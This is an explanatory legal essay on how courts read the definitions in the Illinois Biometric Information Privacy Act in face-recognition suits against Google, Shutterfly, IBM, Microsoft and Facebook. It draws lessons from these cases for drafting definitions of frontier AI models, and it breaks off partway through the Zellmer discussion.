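# What biometric privacy litigation teaches about statutory definitions of AI capabilities

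## Background: the Illinois statute, face recognition and frontier AI laws

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a company to give notice and get written consent before it collects certain data about a person's body, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. People can enforce the Act themselves by suing. Since 2015, many have sued over software that turns a face or a voice into a list of numbers. Judges have had to decide whether words that legislators chose when supermarkets were using finger scanners also describe a neural network.

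Legislators who regulate advanced AI now have much the same drafting problem. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful models since September 2025, and the European Union has its own rules. All of these had to define which models they cover. Those definitions are new, but BIPA's have been litigated for more than a decade, so the cases show how a technical definition holds up when companies and plaintiffs have strong reasons to read it differently.

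### The text of BIPA

In section 5 of the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the Illinois General Assembly found that large companies had picked Chicago and other places in the state to test finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. It reasoned that a person can replace a compromised social security number but not a fingerprint, so someone whose fingerprint is compromised "has no recourse". It also acknowledged that the full ramifications of the technology were "not fully known".

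Section 10 lists the biometric identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and any "scan of hand or face geometry". In *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2017), Judge Edmond Chang of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois contrasted this closed list with statutes that use general words, such as "tangible object", and statutes that name a few items and then add a catch-all, such as "other things of value". BIPA has no catch-all, so software that recognised people by the way they walk would fall outside the Act, however accurate it was, unless a court could fit it under one of the named items.

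Five sentences of exclusions follow the list. They take out:

- writing samples, written signatures, photographs, demographic data, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour, along with human samples used for scientific testing;
- donated organs, tissues and blood;
- biological materials that fall under the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act;
- information captured from a patient in a health care setting, or used for treatment and payment under the federal health privacy law;
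- X-rays, CT and MRI scans and similar images used for medicine or to validate scientific testing.

These exclusions do not all have the same effect. Judge Chang observed that the health care sentence is a true exception, because a hospital's scan of a face before reconstructive surgery would otherwise be on the list. The reference to written signatures probably excludes nothing, since nobody would mistake a signature for an iris scan or a voiceprint. The judge called it a "just to be totally sure" disqualifier. The word "photographs" is harder to classify, and Google built its main defence on it.

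The Act has a second term, biometric information, for anything that is based on a person's biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual", however a company captures, converts, stores or shares it. It does not include information derived from the items excluded from the definition of identifiers. Judge Chang explained that without this second term, a company could convert a fingerprint into a mathematical representation, or give it a serial number, and argue that it no longer held an identifier. The phrase "used to identify an individual" appears in this definition but not in the list of identifiers, and whether an identifier must also identify somebody became one of the main disputes under the Act.

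Section 15 imposes duties for both biometric identifiers and biometric information. Under section 15(a), a private entity "in possession of" either must publish a written policy with a schedule for destroying the data. The deadline is when the original purpose has been satisfied or three years after the person's last contact with the entity, whichever comes first. Under section 15(b), before an entity may "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" the data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, why and for how long, and get a signed release. Other subsections forbid selling the data, restrict disclosure and set a standard of care for storage. A private entity can be an individual, a company or another group, but not a state or local government agency. Section 25 exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial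 privacy law.

A plaintiff must therefore show that the data fits a definition in section 10 and that the company possessed or obtained it. Some of the most important technology cases have depended on whether the company's conduct fit those verbs.

Section 20 gives "any person aggrieved" a right to sue. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The court can also award legal fees and grant an injunction. Since August 2024 the Act has treated repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method as a single violation. Because each class member can claim damages, the total can still be large in a class action against a phone maker or a social network.

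### How software recognises a face

In most current systems, a detector finds the face in a picture, the software crops and straightens it, a neural network converts the crop into a vector (a list of numbers, which researchers usually call an embedding), and the software compares that vector with others. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of the technology, gives figures for how much each step discards. A surveillance image starts as about 2 million pixel values. The detector marks five landmarks on the face, the aligned crop has 12,544 pixels, the vector has 512 numbers, and the comparison produces a single similarity score.

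The step from pixels to vector matters most for the law. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described how they built this step at Google. They trained a network on between 100 and 200 million cropped pictures of about 8 million people, working with three pictures at a time: an anchor *a*, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. If *f* stands for the network's output, the goal of training was to make this true for every such triplet:

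‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The squared distance between two pictures of one person, plus a margin of 0.2, should be smaller than the squared distance to the stranger's picture. Whenever a triplet failed this test, training adjusted the network to reduce the shortfall. Triplets that already passed did not change the network, so the researchers looked for hard ones, in which the stranger's vector was close to the other person's.

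Schroff and colleagues' network learned directly from pixels, without engineers instructing it to measure features such as the width of a nose or the gap between the eyes. It represented each face as 128 numbers, which fit into 128 bytes, and was 99.63% accurate on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. The drafters of the 2008 statute had little reason to ask whether numbers produced this way are a "scan of face geometry".

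A toy example with three numbers instead of 128 shows how the comparison works. Suppose that the network gives one photograph of Anna the vector (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and a second photograph of her (0.25, 0.65, 0.1), while a photograph of Ben gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). To find the distance between two vectors, subtract them number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

Anna and Anna: √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0²) ≈ 0.07

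Anna and Ben: √(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.97

With a threshold of 0.3, the software declares the first pair a match and the second pair different people. With a threshold of 1 it would take Ben for Anna. The developer chooses the threshold, and the choice is a trade: a strict one misses true matches, and a loose one confuses strangers. (Many systems compare the angle between vectors instead of the distance. On that measure, where 1 means the same direction, the two pairs score about 0.996 and 0.40.)

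The same vectors serve several purposes. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, and needs only one comparison and a threshold. Identification is used to find out who somebody is. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the software compares the new vector with every vector in a stored gallery and ranks them by similarity. Clustering sorts pictures into groups that each seem to show one person, as photo apps do when they stack pictures of the same face, and it doesn't require anybody's name. Inspecting the 128 numbers doesn't reveal which of these uses a company intends, so it isn't enough to apply a legal definition that depends on the use.

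Face recognition does not require an ordinary photograph or a network made for faces. *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025) applied off-the-shelf face recognition to CT scans of cancer patients, and the chosen detector found all 140 faces. BIPA's exclusion for CT scans therefore removes something that its list of biometric identifiers might otherwise cover. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* tests both general-purpose image models and models made for faces on face identification and verification.

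Court papers call the stored numbers a "face template," "face signature" or "faceprint," among other names. None of these terms appears in BIPA, and a plaintiff's description of a face template may differ from what an engineer would find in the code.

### Four ways to define a technology

The drafter of a law on face recognition, or on dangerous AI, has at least four ways to say what it covers.

- By listing techniques or objects. BIPA's biometric identifiers are the example: the court asks whether the thing in front of it is a "voiceprint" or a "scan of hand or face geometry".
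- By use. BIPA's biometric information is information "used to identify an individual", so what somebody does with the data helps to decide whether the definition covers it.
- By capability. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, covered a broadly trained model if it performed very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that such a model stayed within the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.
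- By a measurable input. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) covers foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

Section 10 of BIPA describes biometric information as "used to identify" a person, but its definition of "confidential and sensitive information" refers to personal information that "can be used to uniquely identify" one. The drafters evidently knew how to write a definition based on either use or capability. Yet in *Rivera v. Google*, within a few pages, Judge Chang described identifiers both as measurements that "can be used to identify a person" and as measurements "used to identify a person". The difference did not affect that ruling, because the plaintiffs alleged that Google did use the templates to find and group pictures of them. The choice of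 wording could decide a case against a company that holds the data but never uses it to identify anyone.

A statute can also combine more than one of the four kinds of definition. BIPA uses a closed list and a use-based definition that depends on that list, and the EU's rules on AI models combine capability with training compute.

### How courts read a definition

Illinois courts start from the plain and ordinary meaning of a statute's words. If that meaning is clear, they do not consider other evidence of what the legislature wanted. They read the statute as a whole, presume that a word means the same thing wherever it appears, and try to avoid any reading that makes a word redundant. When the statute does not define a word, they often use a dictionary. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), a case about the photo gallery on Samsung phones, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals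 court that covers Illinois, adopted the Illinois Supreme Court's reading of "capture" as "to take, seize, or catch", which came from a 1993 dictionary.

These rules leave some questions open. Courts avoid redundancy only "when possible", as Judge Chang put it, and the exclusion of written signatures seems redundant on any sensible reading. Dictionary definitions of "scan" and "geometry" also do not settle whether the output of a trained network is a scan of geometry.

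How much a ruling shows about a technology depends on the stage of the case. Most of the well-known BIPA opinions decide a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the case before either side has had to produce evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. In *Rivera*, the judge therefore accepted that Google's software had scanned each photograph and made a template recording the plaintiff's "distinct facial measurements". The court held that such a template is a scan of face geometry, but it did not find that Google Photos actually worked that way.

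A successful motion to dismiss can establish even less about what the definition covers. The Samsung plaintiffs lost because their complaint did not plausibly allege that Samsung controlled the data on their phones. The judges wrote in a footnote that they would "assume without deciding" that face templates count as biometric identifiers or biometric information, so the case does not settle whether BIPA covers them.

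Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The judge rules without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Readers can learn more about how a product works from such a ruling, although it still rests on the evidence that two parties chose to present about one product. The ruling may also have little effect on other cases, because one federal district judge's reading of BIPA does not bind another. Judge Chang noted this when he declined to follow a California court's distinction between digital and printed photographs.

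BIPA is a state law, so the Illinois Supreme Court has the last word on its meaning, but large suits against technology companies often end up in federal court. A federal court could hear Rivera's case against Google because she and her fellow plaintiff were citizens of Illinois, Google was not, and enough money was at stake. The Samsung plaintiffs filed in an Illinois court, and Samsung moved the case to federal court under a federal statute on class actions. Where the Illinois Supreme Court has not settled a point, federal judges must, in the Seventh Circuit's words, "predict how the relevant state court would rule". In *G.T. v. Samsung*, they based their prediction on the Illinois Supreme Court's reading of the verbs in section 15(b) and a state appeals court's decision about fingerprint and face unlocking on Apple devices. The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, so a federal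 ruling on such a point is provisional.

### Frontier AI laws

The frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most advanced models, mainly by making them publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's came first, in September 2025, and its text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois followed in July with an act that adds yearly independent audits from 2028. All three define a frontier model in nearly the same words: a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue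 above $500 million. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the EU's AI Act instead places a general-purpose model in the regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Unlike BIPA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no private right to sue and leaves penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, to the state's attorney general. New York's definitions will therefore not be tested by thousands of private plaintiffs with a financial interest in the outcome, as the wording of BIPA's section 10 has been.

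## Google Photos and Shutterfly: scans made from photographs

Google, Facebook and Shutterfly, a website for storing and sharing pictures, ran face recognition on photographs that their users uploaded, rather than scanning anyone in person. When people who appeared in the pictures sued under BIPA, each company argued that because the Act excludes photographs, it must also exclude measurements that software takes from them.

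That answer depends on how the two definitions in section 10 fit together:

1. Biometric identifiers "do not include" photographs.
2. Biometric information does not include "information derived from items or procedures excluded" from the definition of identifiers.
3. Face measurements that software takes from a photograph are information derived from a photograph, so they are not biometric information.
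4. The two definitions describe two stages. An identifier comes from a person's body, and biometric information comes from an identifier. A "scan of face geometry" must therefore come from the person, as a finger scan at a shop till does.
5. Measurements taken from a photograph are then neither identifiers nor biometric information, and BIPA does not apply.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the text closely. Most of the dispute was about step 4, which the companies needed because the plaintiffs claimed that the face templates, not the photographs, were identifiers. Shutterfly replied that it would make no sense for the legislature to exclude data from photographs under one definition and cover the same data under the other.

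The companies found some support elsewhere in the Act and its history. Shutterfly relied on the rule that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, and argued that the other items on the list all involve a person who is physically present. The legislature's example, finger-scan payments, also involves someone who is present. Google added that a signed release is easiest to get face to face. It also quoted one of the bill's sponsors, who had told the Illinois House that the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a fingerprint-scanning company, made the law urgent.

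### How the courts answered

Judges rejected the argument every time, but not always for the same reason. In December 2015 an Illinois federal judge let *Norberg v. Shutterfly* go ahead. Proskauer's *Photo Storage Services Collection of Faceprints May Violate Illinois Biometric Privacy Statute* (2016) describes the order as terse, without a thorough analysis of the exclusions.

Five months later Facebook lost the same argument before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016). The Act lists photographs alongside writing samples, signatures, tattoo descriptions and hair colour, and Judge James Donato concluded from this list that the legislature meant to leave out things that were "more qualitative and non-digital in nature". He read "photographs" to mean paper prints, not image files on the internet. He also noted that scanning a biometric identifier often starts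 from an image, so a blanket exemption for images would undercut the statute. But he said that "scan" and "photograph" might "take on technological dimensions" once the facts about Facebook's software came out.

*Facebook Gets Bad Ruling In Face-Scanning Privacy Case*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called the paper-print reading "fancy footwork" with awkward statutory language. The reading is hard to defend because Section 10 uses the plain word "photographs", which people in 2008 already used for digital pictures. It would also favour a company that digitised an old print over one that received the same portrait as a file, although face recognition software would produce much the same numbers from both.

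Judge Chang rejected Google's argument in *Rivera* in February 2017 without adopting or needing this distinction. Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account, but someone with an account had taken about 11 photographs of her, which uploaded automatically. The other plaintiff, Joseph Weiss, had taken about 21 pictures of himself. Both alleged that Google had not only made the templates and grouped their pictures but also worked out their gender, age, race and location.

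The judge started with the Privacy Act's list of biometric identifiers, which covers particular sets of measurements without specifying how anyone must take them. A fingerprint counts whether a company has it in ink or as a digital image, and he saw no reason to treat a scan of face geometry differently. "It is not the how that is important to the Privacy Act," he wrote. A face template, as the plaintiffs described it, was therefore on the list.

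He then rejected the two-stage structure in step 4. The words "based on" and "derived from" appear in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of identifiers, and the legislature could easily have put them in both. He agreed with Google that the two terms mean different things, but on his reading an identifier is a set of measurements, and biometric information is the result of converting those measurements into another form. Neither definition depends on whether the person was present. He also found that the exclusions gave Google little support because they were too varied to share a common principle.

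Judge Chang also rejected Google's arguments from legislative history. Google noted that the legislature had dropped the term "facial recognition" from an earlier draft. The judge replied that legislators might have dropped it because it was redundant, or because a "scan of facial recognition" is barely grammatical. Google also argued that some legislator would have remarked on the Act's breadth if it applied to anybody running photo-organising software at home. The judge doubted that such software was common in 2008, and that the Act would apply to those users anyway.

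His argument from silence can also support the opposite conclusion. The definition of biometric information covers data "regardless of how it is captured", but the definition of identifiers omits that phrase. If omitting "derived from" shows that the source of an identifier does not matter, omitting "regardless of how it is captured" might show that it does.

Judge Donato's practical point seems stronger. In-person face scanners usually contain a camera, so their measurements also come from an image. If BIPA exempted everything that software derives from an image, "scan of face geometry" would cover very little. To avoid that result, the companies had to distinguish a picture taken for the scan from one taken earlier or by someone else, but section 10 does not make that distinction.

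Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. Judge Chang refused because there was "literally no precedent on Google's side", according to Biometric Update's *Google denied immediate appeal to ruling in face recognition suit*. The Seventh Circuit therefore did not consider the question at that stage.

In *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (September 2017), Judge Joan Gottschall of the same Illinois court accepted more of the defence's argument. Alejandro Monroy lived in Florida and did not use Shutterfly. A user in Chicago had uploaded a picture of him and typed "Alex Monroy" when prompted for a name. The judge accepted steps 1 to 3, agreeing that data from his photograph could not be biometric information. She also called Shutterfly's wider reading "sensible enough at first blush". But she followed *Rivera* in holding that the data could still be an identifier.

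She also questioned the claim that everything else on the list requires a person to be present. According to news reports, a speaker at a security conference had shown how to mimic a fingerprint from photographs, and a researcher had said that high-resolution pictures from a Google search could fool iris scanners. Even if some identifiers could not yet be taken from pictures, she thought it rash to assume that they never could be.

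Shutterfly's evidence from the drafting history was better than Google's. A February 2008 draft gave an open-ended list of examples, including "records of hand or facial geometry", and an early definition of biometric information had no clause on derived data. Judge Gottschall agreed that the later changes reasonably suggested an effort to narrow the law, but they did not suggest that the legislature had limited it to scans made in person, which nobody in the record had mentioned.

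### What the photograph exclusion still does

If a template made from a photograph is an identifier, the exclusion of photographs has little effect. It confirms that a company may store pictures without measuring the faces in them. Judge Chang made this point and gave the comparison of a journalist who records a voice without making a voiceprint. But ordinary photographs are not on the list of identifiers, so the result would be the same without the exclusion. The exclusion might matter for a portrait sharp enough to show the iris, which a plaintiff could otherwise call an iris scan.

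The exclusion has more effect through the clause on derived information. Suppose software makes a template from a photograph and then uses the template to estimate the person's age. The template is an identifier, but on Judge Gottschall's reading the estimate based on it cannot be biometric information, because the estimate also derives from a photograph. The estimates of age, gender and race that the plaintiffs complained about would then fall outside the Act.

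This reading gives the clause a purpose, but it reopens the gap that Judge Chang thought the legislature had closed by defining biometric information. A company could make a template from a photograph, convert it into a code, delete the template and argue that the code is only information derived from a photograph. It would still have needed consent to make the template, but another company that received only the code might have no duties unless a court held that the code was itself a scan of face geometry.

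Courts try to give every word in a statute a purpose, so the small role of the photograph exclusion supports the companies, but only weakly, because the same sentence excludes written signatures, which were never on the list either. The health care exclusion, by contrast, covers "information captured from a patient", which suggests the drafters knew how to exclude information based on its source.

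The same reasoning applies to the exclusion of CT scans. A face template computed from a CT scan is not itself a CT scan, just as Google's templates are not photographs. A hospital that made such a template would probably have to rely on the sentence about patients instead.

### How *Rivera* and *Monroy* ended

Judge Chang warned in 2017 that evidence might show that Google's software did not fit the definition as he read it. No court ever tested this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Rivera* in December 2018 for lack of standing, which in federal court requires that the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. The parties had agreed to postpone deciding whether face templates were biometric identifiers or biometric information. Judge Chang assumed that they were, and repeated in a footnote, "to be crystal clear", that this was only an assumption.

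By then there was evidence of how Google Photos worked. It made a template for each face it detected, compared the templates within one user's private account and grouped pictures of similar faces. A friend of Rivera's had labelled one group "LindaBeth Rivera". Google used the templates only to organise pictures, and nobody outside the company had seen them. The public version of the opinion omits how Google represented a template, the fact a court would most need to decide whether the template was a scan of face geometry. A footnote mentions an email about improving FaceNet, the network that Schroff and colleagues built, but that does not establish what Google Photos stored.

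Rivera and Weiss testified that they had suffered no financial, physical or emotional harm beyond feeling offended. Judge Chang found that storing the templates caused no concrete injury, following an earlier Seventh Circuit decision on a cable company's customer records. Whether creating the templates without their knowledge caused one was "a close question", but he noted that people show their faces in public every day and again found no concrete injury. A California judge had reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit held in another case that collecting biometric data without informed consent is a concrete injury, so a federal court would probably not end *Rivera* on this ground today.

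The plaintiffs suing Google appealed in January 2019 and filed a new case in Illinois state court the same day, according to the *Rivera et al v. Google LLC Settlement Agreement*. Google settled for $100 million. IAPP's *Google to pay settlement to Illinois residents for BIPA violations* (2022) reported payments of $154 each to a class of roughly 420,000 people. Monroy dropped his suit against Shutterfly, and the company told MediaPost, in *Privacy Case Against Shutterfly Withdrawn*, that there had been "no settlement of any kind".

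### The Diversity in Faces cases

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a dataset of more than 99 million Flickr users' pictures. IBM selected about a million of them to make Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to reduce bias in face recognition. Two Illinois residents whose pictures were in it, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset. Neither plaintiff had used the defendants' face recognition products or given the defendants his pictures.

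IBM's measurements, as the plaintiffs described them, were closer to the everyday meaning of "face geometry" than a learned vector is. IBM located 68 key points on each face and calculated distances, areas and ratios. It also recorded skin colour, symmetry, pose, and predictions of age and gender.

In *Vance v. IBM* (2020), Judge Charles Kocoras of the Illinois federal court followed *Rivera* and found that the dataset contained measurements that "can be used to identify Plaintiffs", but he did not explain how. The complaint alleged that each picture could lead back to a Flickr account, but such a link identifies a person without using the shape of their face.

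Microsoft made the photograph argument again in *Vance v. Microsoft Corporation* (2021). Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington observed that defendants had already raised it at least four times and that every court had rejected it. He held that the "comprehensive set of annotations" was a scan of face geometry, although it might not be biometric information. He considered the annotations as a whole. If he had considered them separately, he would have had to ask whether skin colour and predicted age were "physical descriptions" or "demographic data", both of which section 10 excludes.

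Judge Robart also held that downloading the dataset was a way to "otherwise obtain" biometric data under section 15(b). Microsoft had argued that a company needed consent only if it collected the data directly from a person, but he found no such limit in the text. Together with the ruling on photographs, this meant that a company could owe duties to people it had never dealt with because of measurements another company had made from their pictures.

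The later rulings for Microsoft and Amazon did not change that reading. Both companies won summary judgment in October 2022 because BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, as Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* reports. The plaintiffs had not shown that the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* adds that even storing encrypted pieces of the dataset on an Illinois server would not have been enough to bring Microsoft under the law. IBM and the plaintiffs agreed to dismiss their case. Google, which the same plaintiffs sued, settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

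### Excluding an input but not its derivatives

BIPA excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry. The judges asked whether the software's output was a covered scan and gave almost no weight to the exclusion of the photograph it was made from. The definition could therefore apply to any picture of a face once software had measured it, which went far beyond the shop and cafeteria scanners that the legislature had described.

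In May 2016, State Senator Terry Link proposed an amendment that, as Judge Gottschall described it, would have excluded both physical and digital photographs and limited "scan" to scans made in person. It stalled a day later. Excluding digital photographs would have overcome Judge Donato's reasoning but not Judge Chang's, since a template is not a digital photograph either. Limiting "scan" to scans made in person would have protected the companies. A legislature can also explicitly exclude data generated from photographs, as Washington's did in its biometric law.

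A clause about derivatives has to specify how far it extends, because other products are usually derived from a template. The plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft had used IBM's measurements to improve its face recognition software, which would make the improved software a further derivative of their photographs. Willkie (2022) reports, however, that Microsoft and Amazon evaluated the dataset and decided not to use it. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether a model trained on face measurements is "based on" the identifiers of the people whose faces were measured.

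## Facebook Tag Suggestions: identifiers that must identify

After Facebook lost its argument about photographs, the lawsuits against it depended on the numbers its software computed from them. Two groups of people sued over Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the faces in uploaded pictures. Facebook's users obtained a $650 million settlement. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook but appeared in his friends' pictures, lost in 2024 when a federal appeals court held that the numbers computed from his face could not identify him, so BIPA did not cover them.

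### How the feature worked

A tag names a person in a photograph and links to that person's Facebook profile. Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in 2010. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described its four stages:

1. Detection: the software looked for faces in a new photograph and cropped each one it found.
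2. Alignment: it centred the face, turned it to the front and scaled it. If this failed, the process stopped.
3. Representation: it computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that particular picture of the face.
4. Classification: it compared the signature with stored "face templates". If it found a match, Facebook suggested a tag.

Facebook kept the templates on its servers. It deleted each signature right after the comparison, whether or not it matched, so a signature existed for only "a tiny fraction of a second".

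Only Facebook users had templates. According to *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion by Judge Sandra Ikuta, Facebook made one when a user had been in at least one tagged photo, had not opted out and met some other criteria. The software compared each new signature only with the templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had turned on face recognition.

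Judge Ikuta described templates as face signatures that Facebook had already matched to a user's profile. On that description, templates differed from other signatures mainly in that Facebook kept them and knew whose they were. Zellmer's face went through the same four stages as a user's, but Facebook had no template of him to match it with.

### The users' case

In May 2018 both sides asked Judge James Donato, who had rejected Facebook's photograph argument two years earlier, to rule without a trial. He refused in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018), largely because they disagreed about whether the software scanned "face geometry". Their dispute was about how to describe what the source code did; they had no serious disagreement about its contents.

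The users relied on a Facebook research paper about DeepFace, a face recognition network. Facebook accepted that the paper described its technology. DeepFace began aligning a face by finding six points at the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth. Its representation stage then captured correlations between distant parts of the picture, such as the position and shape of the eyes and mouth. The users' expert, Atif Hashmi, examined the code and concluded that the final numbers represented facial landmarks or features.

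Facebook's expert, Matthew Turk, said the network analysed every pixel and had learned for itself which combinations of pixel values distinguished one face from another. It would compute a "face signature" even for a picture of something other than a face.

Facebook argued that a "scan of face geometry" had to involve an express measurement, such as the distance between the eyes, nose and ears. Judge Donato relied on dictionary definitions, under which "scan" can mean to examine systematically to obtain data and "geometry" can mean a configuration, or "relative arrangement of parts or elements". Neither definition requires measuring distances, depths or angles, so Facebook could lose even if Turk was right about how the network had learned.

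The judge called the disagreement "a quintessential dispute of fact" and left it to a jury. But the parties agreed on what the code did, so much of the remaining dispute was over whether the statute's words fitted that process, which is closer to a question of law. He also wrote that the legislature clearly intended to regulate new biometric technology "in whatever specific form it takes". That claim is hard to reconcile with section 10's closed list, though his dictionary argument does not depend on it.

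Facebook also argued that it should owe no damages, even for negligence, because it had reasonably understood BIPA to exclude data taken from photographs. Judge Donato rejected this argument because the users had produced internal emails suggesting that Facebook knew it was collecting what is "normally referred to as biometric data", and because ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. He left open whether a reasonable mistake might protect the company from the $5,000 award for intentional or reckless violations. A company that misreads an unclear definition could still owe $1,000 to each person affected.

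The judge had set the trial for July 2018, but Facebook got permission to appeal his decision to let the users sue as a class. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the users in *Patel* in August 2019. Judge Ikuta wrote that Facebook's technology extracted "geometric data points", such as the distance between the eyes, nose and ears. The users had alleged this, and Turk had denied it. The appeal was about whether the users had alleged a concrete injury and could sue together. The court did not have to decide who was right about the technology, so her description is weak evidence of how the software worked.

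The court found a concrete injury partly because of what Facebook could do with a face template. Facebook could find the same person in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs uploaded each day, work out when that person had been at a particular place and identify nearby friends. Judge Ikuta also considered future technology, writing that it seemed likely someone could be identified from a surveillance photo taken in the street, and that a template might unlock a phone. The users did not have to show that Facebook had done any of these things.

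Facebook later settled with its users for $650 million, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy claims proceed against Meta and Google*. No jury decided whether a network that learns its own features scans face geometry.

### What the Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer*

Zellmer sued on behalf of people in Illinois who did not use Facebook. In 2022 Judge Donato ruled against him on the consent claim, reasoning that the legislature could not have meant to make Facebook get written releases from "total strangers", because Facebook would then have to abandon Tag Suggestions everywhere.

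Judge Nelson and two colleagues rejected that reasoning. Section 15(b) forbids a company to collect "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent. Since the legislature mentioned persons as well as customers, the Act protects people who have no relationship with the company. Illinois courts apply clear language even when the consequences are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise", so the burden on Facebook did not justify excluding them.

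The court then ruled for Facebook on a different ground. Zellmer had argued that every scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier because section 10 lists it as one, and that only biometric information has to identify somebody. Judge Nelson replied that this reading would give the word "identifier" no effect. An identifier, he said, is "one that identifies", and that ordinary meaning still applies when a statute defines the term. To be covered, an item must therefore be on the list and be able to identify someone. BIPA excludes photographs even though they may identify someone, and it does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone.

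Judge Nelson relied mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Bond v. United States*. Carol Anne Bond had spread chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to give her husband's lover a rash. Federal prosecutors charged her under a chemical weapons law that defined such weapons to include any "toxic chemical". The Supreme Court held that the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" limited the definition, and that preventing chemical warfare did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Judge Nelson also cited other decisions in which the Court gave weight to the words "navigable" and "violent" in terms Congress had defined.

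He found support in BIPA itself. Retina scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and the other items on its list are all unique to a person, and courts generally give the words in a list similar meanings. The Act's definition of confidential and sensitive information also depends on the ability to identify someone. He reasoned that the legislature did not need to repeat this in the definition of identifiers because the word "identifier" already conveyed it.

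The court required only that the data be able to identify someone, whether or not the company used it to do so. It relied on *Hazlitt v. Apple*, in which an Illinois federal judge had rejected Apple's argument that face scans fell outside the Act because Apple did not use them to identify people. Facebook, by contrast, argued that it could not identify non-users at all.

### How strong is the reading?

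The word "identifier" gives the court's reading some support. Data that nobody can link to a person also poses little of the danger that worried the legislature in 2008. An Illinois federal judge raised a practical argument in a ruling four days before *Zellmer*, asking how a business could notify people and get their consent if a face scan could not identify them, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* reports.

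*Bond* is a weaker precedent. The Supreme Court was struck by the gap between a household irritant and what people normally understand by "chemical weapon", but a scan of face geometry is among the first things most people would think of as a "biometric identifier". The Court was also reluctant to let federal prosecutors take over a local assault case, and a state's own privacy law raises no such concern. Section 10 also provides that "biometric identifier" "means" the items on its list. Drafters normally use "means" for a complete definition, so that readers don't also have to consult a dictionary.

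The list can also be used to argue against the requirement. Judge Nelson wrote that each item is unique to a person and can identify someone "in the proper context". If that is true of every scan of face geometry, the requirement excludes nothing; otherwise, the court has to say what the proper context is. A fingerprint on a glass identifies nobody until an investigator compares it with a known person's print, yet it is plainly on the list.

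The court refused to consider how hard it would be for Facebook to get consent from strangers. But a few pages later, it gave as one reason for its reading of "identifier" that Meta (formerly Facebook) would not have to "abandon key services" or face perpetual liability. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, Eric Goldman called this ironic because the district court had relied on the same considerations.

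The threat to Facebook's services may have been smaller than it sounded. In the users' case, Judge Donato had seen evidence that Facebook could turn features on or off in particular states "with apparent ease". Turning a feature off in Illinois would not have solved the whole problem, because someone in Indiana can upload a picture of a friend from Chicago.

### The evidence about face signatures

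Judge Donato found, in a single sentence, a genuine factual dispute over whether a face signature could identify Zellmer. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the record and found none.

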